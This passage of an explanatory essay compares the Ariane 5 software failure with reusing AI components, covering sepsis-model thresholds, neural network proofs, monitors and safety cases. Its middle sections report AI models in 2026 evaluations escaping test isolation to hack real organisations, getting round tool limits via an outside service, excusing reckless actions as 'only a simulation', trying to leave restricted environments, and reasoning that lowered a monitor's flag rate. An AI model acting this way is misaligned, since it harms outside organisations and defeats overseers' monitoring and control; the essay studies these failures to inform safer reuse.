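The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured. But the score that triggered an alert varied widely between sites. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but at none of the other three. If Michigan copied Emory's setting of 37, it would miss more than the intended 40% of cases. An update can cause the same problem. Studies of the first version used alert scores of 5, 6 and 8, so a hospital that installed the second version and kept its old setting would probably flag far more patients than it had planned. Garlington had similarly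 argued that the limit in the proposed precondition for BH would be useless if the program scaled the number differently.

The last row of the table comes from a restriction that the developer, Epic, did state. Epic recommends disregarding the model's scores in the first hour of care for patients without a complete blood count, because those scores are unreliable. Lions wanted this sort of declaration for the SRI. But only the hospital knows how quickly its laboratory works, and in Michigan nearly a third of the sepsis cases began before the model could give a reliable score.

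If sepsis were less common, a smaller share of the model's flags would be correct, even if the model stayed equally good at recognising it. At the Michigan setting, the model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 17% of the other patients. Among 1,000 visits with 41 cases of sepsis, it would make about 25 correct flags and 163 false ones, so 13% of its flags would be correct. At MetroHealth's rate of 18 cases per 1,000, it would make about 11 correct flags and 167 false ones, so 6% would be correct.

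### Why the bound is hard to write down

An engineer could have stated the limit on BH as one pair of numbers and then traced it back to a limit on the rocket's flight. For a model with 20 inputs, setting a range for each input is not enough, because values that are ordinary on their own can form an unusual combination. If each input can be low, normal or high, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, which is more than 15,000 times the number of visits in the 2026 study. That is too many to test, but the figure does not measure how often the model fails, because most of these combinations will never occur and a model often works on cases unlike those it was trained on. A language model accepts any text, so its possible inputs are impractical even to count. Its developer can describe a suitable use in words, such as "questions from adults about their bills", but no one knows exactly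 where good performance stops.

The sepsis model also gives no warning when it fails. In the SRI, an out-of-range BH raised an exception, and the failure was obvious within seconds. The sepsis model produces a score between 0 and 100 whether or not its assumptions hold, and researchers found the missed cases in Michigan only when they compared scores with patient records. A silent failure might have been better in the SRI, because the flight did not need BH, but a hospital does need the sepsis score. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the model's first version.

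The number of settings differs too. The Ariane 5 programme had one new launcher to compare with its SRI, and an engineer with the right data could have made the comparison in an afternoon. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model. If it suited 95% of them, it would not suit about 37, and an average over all the hospitals would not show which ones. A general-purpose language model can be used in far more settings, many of them unknown to its developer. Wide reuse does let people who find a problem at one site warn the others, whereas the Ariane 5 programme had no earlier customer to learn from. Epic's second version, for example, addressed several of the criticisms that followed the Michigan study.

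A reused AI component most closely resembles the Ariane software's horizontal bias variable (BH) in how its assumption stays hidden. The assumption was true throughout the old setting, so neither tests nor experience there could expose it, and different people understood the component and the new setting.

### Tools, permissions and people

When a chat model makes a mistake in its text, a person usually decides what to do with that text. An *agent* is a model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser, and uses the result of each action to choose the next, so its mistakes can have effects before anyone notices them.

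Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives some recent examples involving Claude, the company's family of AI models. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it used an outside service to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the second case shows that the tool's limits restricted the model only as long as it did not look for another route.

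Human oversight is also easy to take for granted. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts from the new sepsis model to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. If tired nurses start to dismiss the alerts, patients lose the benefit even though the model's AUROC stays the same. A safeguard in Anthropic's coding product also depends on someone being there, because after it blocks three actions in a row, it prompts the user to decide whether to continue.

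### Tests with an open connection

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 9 September Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. That search found no incidents of similar severity beyond these three and a fourth, from January, that the company had identified in August.

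All four happened during tests of hacking skill built by an outside company, Irregular. In such a test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find hidden information on another machine. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards in its released models, to measure what the model itself can do. That is safe only if the test is sealed off. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the open connection.

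In the most serious data breach, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, 15 real systems ran harmful software that a model had published as part of the exercise. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in the July announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had let a model reach the internet, according to a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). CTV News reported that Meta was investigating. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was the same kind as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give more details about what its model had done, so outsiders cannot judge how much the model's conduct contributed.

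| Case | What turned out to be false | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | The test had no internet access | Anthropic and Irregular, who also put it in the model's instructions or environment |
| Meta | The test had no internet access | Meta, apparently, with an environment from Irregular |
| OpenAI | The isolation would hold against the models | OpenAI |

In the first row, the false sentence came from Anthropic, which wrote the instructions, and the open connection came from Irregular, which supplied the environment. Ariane 5 was similar, in that the limit on BH and the trajectory belonged to different partners.

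A British case shows that isolation was not the only issue. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. (In AI, "alignment" means that a model acts as people intend. It has nothing to do with the SRI's alignment function.)

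### The models' own part

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On that account, the models acted reasonably on a false belief about their surroundings, much as the SRI followed its specification. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now found recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

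The models differed from one another:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- **Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the evidence to make this less plausible, and its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
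- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it had a complete replica. Later it realised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns it carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

The conduct of Mythos 5 may have a cause much like the history of BH. Many of Anthropic's training exercises use imitation websites and applications, where "this is only a simulation" is true. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of the training runs for Mythos 5, the model used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. The assumption was correct every time, so it did no outside harm until a test had a real connection. This explanation is a hypothesis,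 and Anthropic found no definite root cause. Anthropic also considers the excuse worrying even when it is true.

The cases differ in what the component could have done about the false assumption. The alignment function could not take into account whether the rocket had left the pad. The models had strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and one eventually acted on it. Switching off alignment would have saved Flight 501, and according to Anthropic, a sealed test would have prevented all four incidents. But switching off alignment would have removed the SRI's problem, while sealing the test would not change how the model behaves, and the same model may next go to a customer who deliberately gives it internet access.

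Biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs when the company tried it on the transcripts. The monitor is itself a model that reads transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the model's written reasoning was included, and about 50% of the same actions when the reasoning was removed. Its developers had evidently not allowed for reasoning that would make the monitor less likely to flag an action.

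### When the model itself changes

Programmers can often change one function without changing the rest of a program, but further training adjusts numbers that a model uses for many tasks at once, so it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Anthropic tested this with a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face, making the hacking easy so that the test measured willingness rather than skill. Eight of its ordinary models never carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its exercises were marked, known as reward hacking, did so in 38% of runs. The habit had spread to a different kind of task. Because this was an unusual form of training tested in a company's own simulation, the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's fine-tuning does damage. But it does show that results for the original model can't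 simply be assumed to hold for a retrained one.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse safety test results were within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a halfway point with more of these exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

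Updates can also improve a component's behavior. In coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none. A customer who switches between them gets a component that behaves very differently under nearly the same name. Evidence about a modified model may also not apply to the unmodified one. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model in the 2026 sepsis study performs without fine-tuning, because every hospital in the study had fine-tuned it.

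Anthropic audits its models before release, but those audits had not included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Nor did they adequately cover tasks that take thousands of steps, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. This is much like testing the SRI without an Ariane 5 trajectory, but the gap is harder to close. The SRI software could not distinguish a simulator from a real flight, so it failed the same way in both. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took those actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test could not show whether they would have avoided those actions on the real internet.

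## What would justify reusing an assured AI component?

Anyone who moves an assured AI component to a new setting has to show that its assumptions hold there, and the Inquiry Board's recommendations are a sensible place to start. Five of them apply almost unchanged: declaring the restrictions on use, identifying implicit assumptions, putting the new operating data in the specification, testing the real unit in a closed loop, and continuing to send the best available output. AI developers already do something like each of these, but the evidence that these practices work is much better for some than for others.

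### Declaring the restrictions

The nearest AI practice to the declaration Lions wanted is the documentation that developers publish with a model. In the European Union, part of this is a legal duty. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to give companies that build it into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The minimum contents include:

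- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software;
- the type and origin of its training data.

Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The list does not include test results or test conditions, so a customer could receive every item on it and still not know the circumstances in which the model stops performing well.

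The Act's duty for high-risk systems is closer to what Lions had in mind. When those rules take effect, the instructions for use must state the accuracy the provider measured and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could change it. A company that makes an existing system high-risk by giving it a new purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the work falls to the party that knows the new setting. But as with the SRI, a developer can declare only the limits it has identified.

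Epic's restriction on early sepsis scores was a useful declared limit because Epic had noticed the problem and stated it in terms that each hospital could measure.

The fourth of the Board's recommendations in ESA's list also asks the programme to make all critical software "a Configuration Controlled Item", which means nobody changes it without a recorded decision. The AI equivalent is to fix the exact version of a model and treat every update as a new component. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved so differently in coding tasks that evidence about one would have been badly misleading about the other.

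### A neural network proof as a contract

Developers can make some assumptions of a neural network completely explicit by proving a theorem about it. For an image classifier, the usual theorem has this form:

for every input x with |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for each i, the network assigns x to the same class as p

Here p is one particular picture, pᵢ is its i-th colour value, and ε is a small distance. This is an assume-guarantee contract in which A contains the inputs within ε of p, and G contains the inputs that the network assigns to the same class as p. The programs that prove such theorems work rather like the interval analysis of the toy alignment function. They carry ranges of values through the network layer by layer, and split a range into smaller pieces when the result is too loose to decide whether the theorem holds.

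Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 2/255, or about 0.008, so each value may shift by two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. If a new camera makes the picture 5% brighter, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.525, a shift of about three times ε. Or suppose the new software sends colour values from 0 to 255 and nobody converts them, so 0.5 arrives as 127.5. In both cases the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply because its precondition, that the input is near p, is false. The network still assigns every picture to a class, without any warning.

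The scaling mistake is easy to correct once someone knows which format the network expects. The new camera is a harder problem, because the proofs carry over only if every picture it might take lies within ε of a verified picture, and in practice almost none will.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of thirteen tools on problems that each consisted of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving that the postcondition held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for transformer image classifiers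 used two networks with only about 70,000 parameters each, because the designers had shrunk them to make verification practical.

The 94% depends on which problems people submit, so a better guide is the share of ordinary test pictures for which a proof succeeds. One team measured this share on 10,000 pictures for each of six networks, which it had trained to be easy to verify. The table shows three of them. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small pictures, with 10 and 200 classes respectively.

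| Pictures and ε | Network classifies the original correctly | It also provably does so for every picture within ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A larger ε would make the contract easier to reuse, but the network trained for the larger ε got far fewer unaltered pictures right.

Most real changes of setting are much bigger than these. In one benchmark, a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses networks trained on German traffic signs. The best network recognised 96% of German test signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had kept only the kinds of sign that the foreign collections shared with the German one. Each network's verification problems cover only three German photographs, so solving them all would not show how well it recognises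 Chinese signs.

Proofs are more useful for reuse when a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The competition also includes networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. The best three tools settled all 186 problems about these networks. An engineer can compare a range of speeds or distances with how a new aircraft flies, a comparison nobody made for BH.

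With language, much of the difficulty lies outside the proof. In the competition's benchmark for sentences, the proof covers a tiny two-layer classifier that receives 30 numbers for each sentence, but not the separate, much larger model that produces those numbers. If a company replaced the larger model, the proof would still be valid for the classifier, but the numbers would no longer mean the same thing.

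The proofs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and one unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Many of the methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. The ATV's navigation algorithm had a problem of this kind.

### Working backwards from the whole system

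An engineer with a robustness proof for a network still has to check whether the guarantee is enough for the system around it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts with the system and calculates what it needs from the network. This is close to the Board's request to identify implicit assumptions, except that a program identifies them.

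Their case is an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway by camera. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and at what angle it points. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the controller and the plane's movement as a finite set of states. In the simplest version, distance and angle each have three bands.
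2. Check that the system is safe if the network is always right. (It was.)
3. Let the network give any answer at all, right or wrong, and find every sequence of answers that leads to an unsafe state.
4. Rule out those sequences. What remains is the *weakest assumption*, which permits every mistake that does no harm.

For example, suppose the plane is well to one side and pointing further outwards. The controller will still steer back towards the centre if the network wrongly reports that the plane is near the centre but gets the angle right, or wrongly reports that the plane points straight ahead but gets the side right. Requiring the network always to be accurate would have been much stricter than the system needs.

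The assumptions had far fewer states than the controller and plane together. In the simplest version, the combined system had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 distance bands, the system had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The assumption suits reuse mainly because it refers to the network's answers rather than the images it receives. A new camera or different weather does not invalidate the assumption, though either may make the network violate it more often. Someone must still show that the assumption holds for the actual camera and network. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this "infeasible", so it has to be tested. The results they used show why tests should cover positions away from the centre. On 11,108 images, the network chose the right distance band 96% of the time when the plane was near the centre,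 but only 60% of the time on one side and 32% on the other. If a plane spends most of its time near the centre, the network's average accuracy will look much better than its accuracy in the positions where a mistake matters most.

### New data and tests in the loop

The AI practice closest to putting Ariane 5's trajectory in the specification is to collect data from the new site, adjust the model to it and test the result there. The best available evidence for this practice is the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which did much better than the first once hospitals had fine-tuned it. Its design had also changed, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to local data. The wide variation between sites in the right alert score better supports local testing, because no hospital could have known the right score for its patients without their records.

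Before staff rely on such a model, a hospital can run it silently on current patients and compare its scores with their outcomes. This tests the real component on real inputs, but nobody acts on the scores, so the test is open-loop, like the wiring checks on the real SRI. It cannot show whether nurses will ignore the alerts, or whether earlier treatment will change the records used to train the next version. A closed-loop trial has to let the model affect patients, so it needs to start small and be closely supervised.

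The Board also asked for complete simulations "before any mission", so one successful set of simulations was not supposed to cover every later flight. An AI agent likewise needs new simulations whenever it gets new tools or permissions. But simulation is weaker evidence for a model that may behave differently when it detects that its environment is simulated.

### Monitors and what happens after an alarm

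If nobody can show beforehand that an assumption will hold, a *run-time monitor* can check it during use. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their weakest assumption into a monitor that reads each TaxiNet estimate and aborts if acting on it would break a safety limit. They checked the combined system and confirmed that it never broke either limit.

The drawback is that the plane often stops. The chance of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. For a plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the published error rates for one version imply an abort chance of about 8% within two rounds of estimate and command, 27% within five and 49% within ten. Within the model, every abort blocks a command that would have taken the plane off the taxiway or turned it too far.

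The monitor has an environment assumption of its own. It receives only the network's estimates, not a measurement of the plane's true position. It can still follow the plane because the controller always responds the same way to a given estimate, and the model plane always responds the same way to a given command. The seven states of the assumption correspond to the seven positions the model plane can safely occupy. The monitor therefore works like the SRI, by adding up changes from a known starting point. If the real plane skidded, the monitor would keep tracking from the wrong position.

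More commonly, a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs by scoring how much each input differs from the training data and raising an alarm above some threshold. It will miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some familiar ones, and lowering the threshold reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. Suppose, with invented rates, that it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

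| Of 100,000 inputs | 100 are unfamiliar | 50,000 are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 95 | 47,500 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 5 | 2,500 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 95% |

In the first setting, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. In the second, most alarms are correct, but the monitor misses 2,500 unfamiliar inputs and the component is unavailable half the time. The 95% was also measured in one setting, with particular kinds of unfamiliar input, so someone has to assure the monitor for the new setting too. Measured rates can change a lot, as Anthropic found when it hid a model's written reasoning from its monitor.

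An alarm helps only if there is something safe to do next, and a rocket in flight cannot stop the way a taxiing plane can. The Board therefore wanted engineers to confine exceptions to the task in which they occur and "devise backup capabilities", in addition to having sensors keep sending their best data.

The online essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one arrangement that builds this in. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler and more conservative one in reserve. Engineers check, a few steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, and switch to it before that stops being true, instead of trying to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. The simple controller must not share the fault that caused the alarm. A backup model that learned from the same data as the main one may fail on the same inputs,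 as the second SRI did.

### Deployment conditions in a safety case

A safety case can bring these pieces together because it is an argument for one claim about one system in one setting. For a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the claim might be that offering it through a chat service will not significantly help anyone carry out a cyberattack. That claim includes the model's version, tools, users and safeguards. The argument usually takes one of a few forms, and each depends on different conditions.

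| Argument | Conditions | What should reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not capable of the harm | This version, these tools, no further training by customers | An update, a new tool, fine-tuning, or a better way to draw out the model's abilities |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Filters and monitors are on, and customers reach the model only through them | Release of the model's parameters, or a reliable way round the filters |
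| The model would not attempt the harm | It behaves in use as it does in tests | A changed training method, or signs that it distinguishes tests from real use |

The SRI lacked the triggers in the right-hand column. Its qualification had no condition that a new launcher would visibly break, so nothing forced anyone to reopen it. Triggers still depend on someone noticing the change. In the 2026 incidents, the test environment had an internet connection for months before the companies knew, and a safety case that listed "no internet access" as a condition would have stayed formally valid throughout.

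An expiry date guards against this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a proposal to deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. People then have to check regularly even the conditions that nobody suspects have changed, though they repeat the work when nothing has.

### The dispute over world models

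*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that proof play a much larger part, because tests alone cannot cover every input and every future setting. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the safety specification is the guarantee.

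Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for an open setting. Andrew Dickson, whom the essay quotes, argues that the guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals requiring a model of biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers still do not know what much of our own genetic material does.

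The essay, by one of the proposal's co-authors, concedes that a world model is never a perfect copy of the world but argues that it only has to be sound, meaning that whatever it rules out cannot happen. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. This answers part of the objection, because proving the SRI safe on Ariane 5 would not have required the exact trajectory. A reliable upper limit on how fast horizontal velocity builds up would have been enough, had the launcher stayed within it.

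A sound model can still be useless. The toy alignment program with no limits on growth had a sound description of the rocket, but the analysis produced only an alarm. A sound model of how a stranger will react to an email would have to allow for so many reactions that the verifier could approve hardly any email. One commenter on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound models tight enough to be useful are feasible. That is too sweeping if it includes closed settings like the taxiway, where the model covers a few quantities and a few commands. For open settings, the essay offers reasons for hope but no working example. It mentions a table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but the essay acknowledges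 that it had no proven limit on its error.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero when engineers could at best offer estimates. The essay calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that some part overheats. That is correct, but the 1% bound holds only if the world model is accurate. The chance that the model is wrong adds to the risk, and will often be larger than the proven bound.

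The same commenter approves of run-time monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. That would be fair for an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one needs a monitor to check its condition. The essay proposes such a monitor, with a switch to more cautious behaviour when observations depart from the model. Whether this is enough depends on how much time is left after the first sign of trouble, and Flight 501 had only about two seconds.

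Much also depends on whether AI can help build the models, as the essay expects. There is some recent evidence that it can help with proofs. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition settled 3,108 problems with no recorded incorrect answer, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding program. But this is only weak evidence that AI can help build world models, because a computer can often expose a wrong proof by quickly checking a counterexample, while a wrong world model may look right until the world departs from it.

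The Ariane 5 failure is a reason to be especially suspicious of the essay's claim that costs should fall over time because developers can reuse a world model and a safety specification for one AI system after another. The world model would then be a reused component too. If it described people who read an AI's advice before acting on it, but the next system acted without asking them, that assumption would be false even if every proof based on the model were correct.

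A proof can still help by limiting doubt to a named assumption, provided that someone can check that assumption in the new setting. An engineer can do this for the collision-avoidance networks. For the taxiing plane, the only doubts left are whether it moves as the model describes and whether it can safely stop, and engineers can test both. For an image classifier used with a new camera, the proof assumes that every picture lies within ε of one already verified. The user can be almost certain that this is false, so the case for reuse has to come from tests with the new camera.
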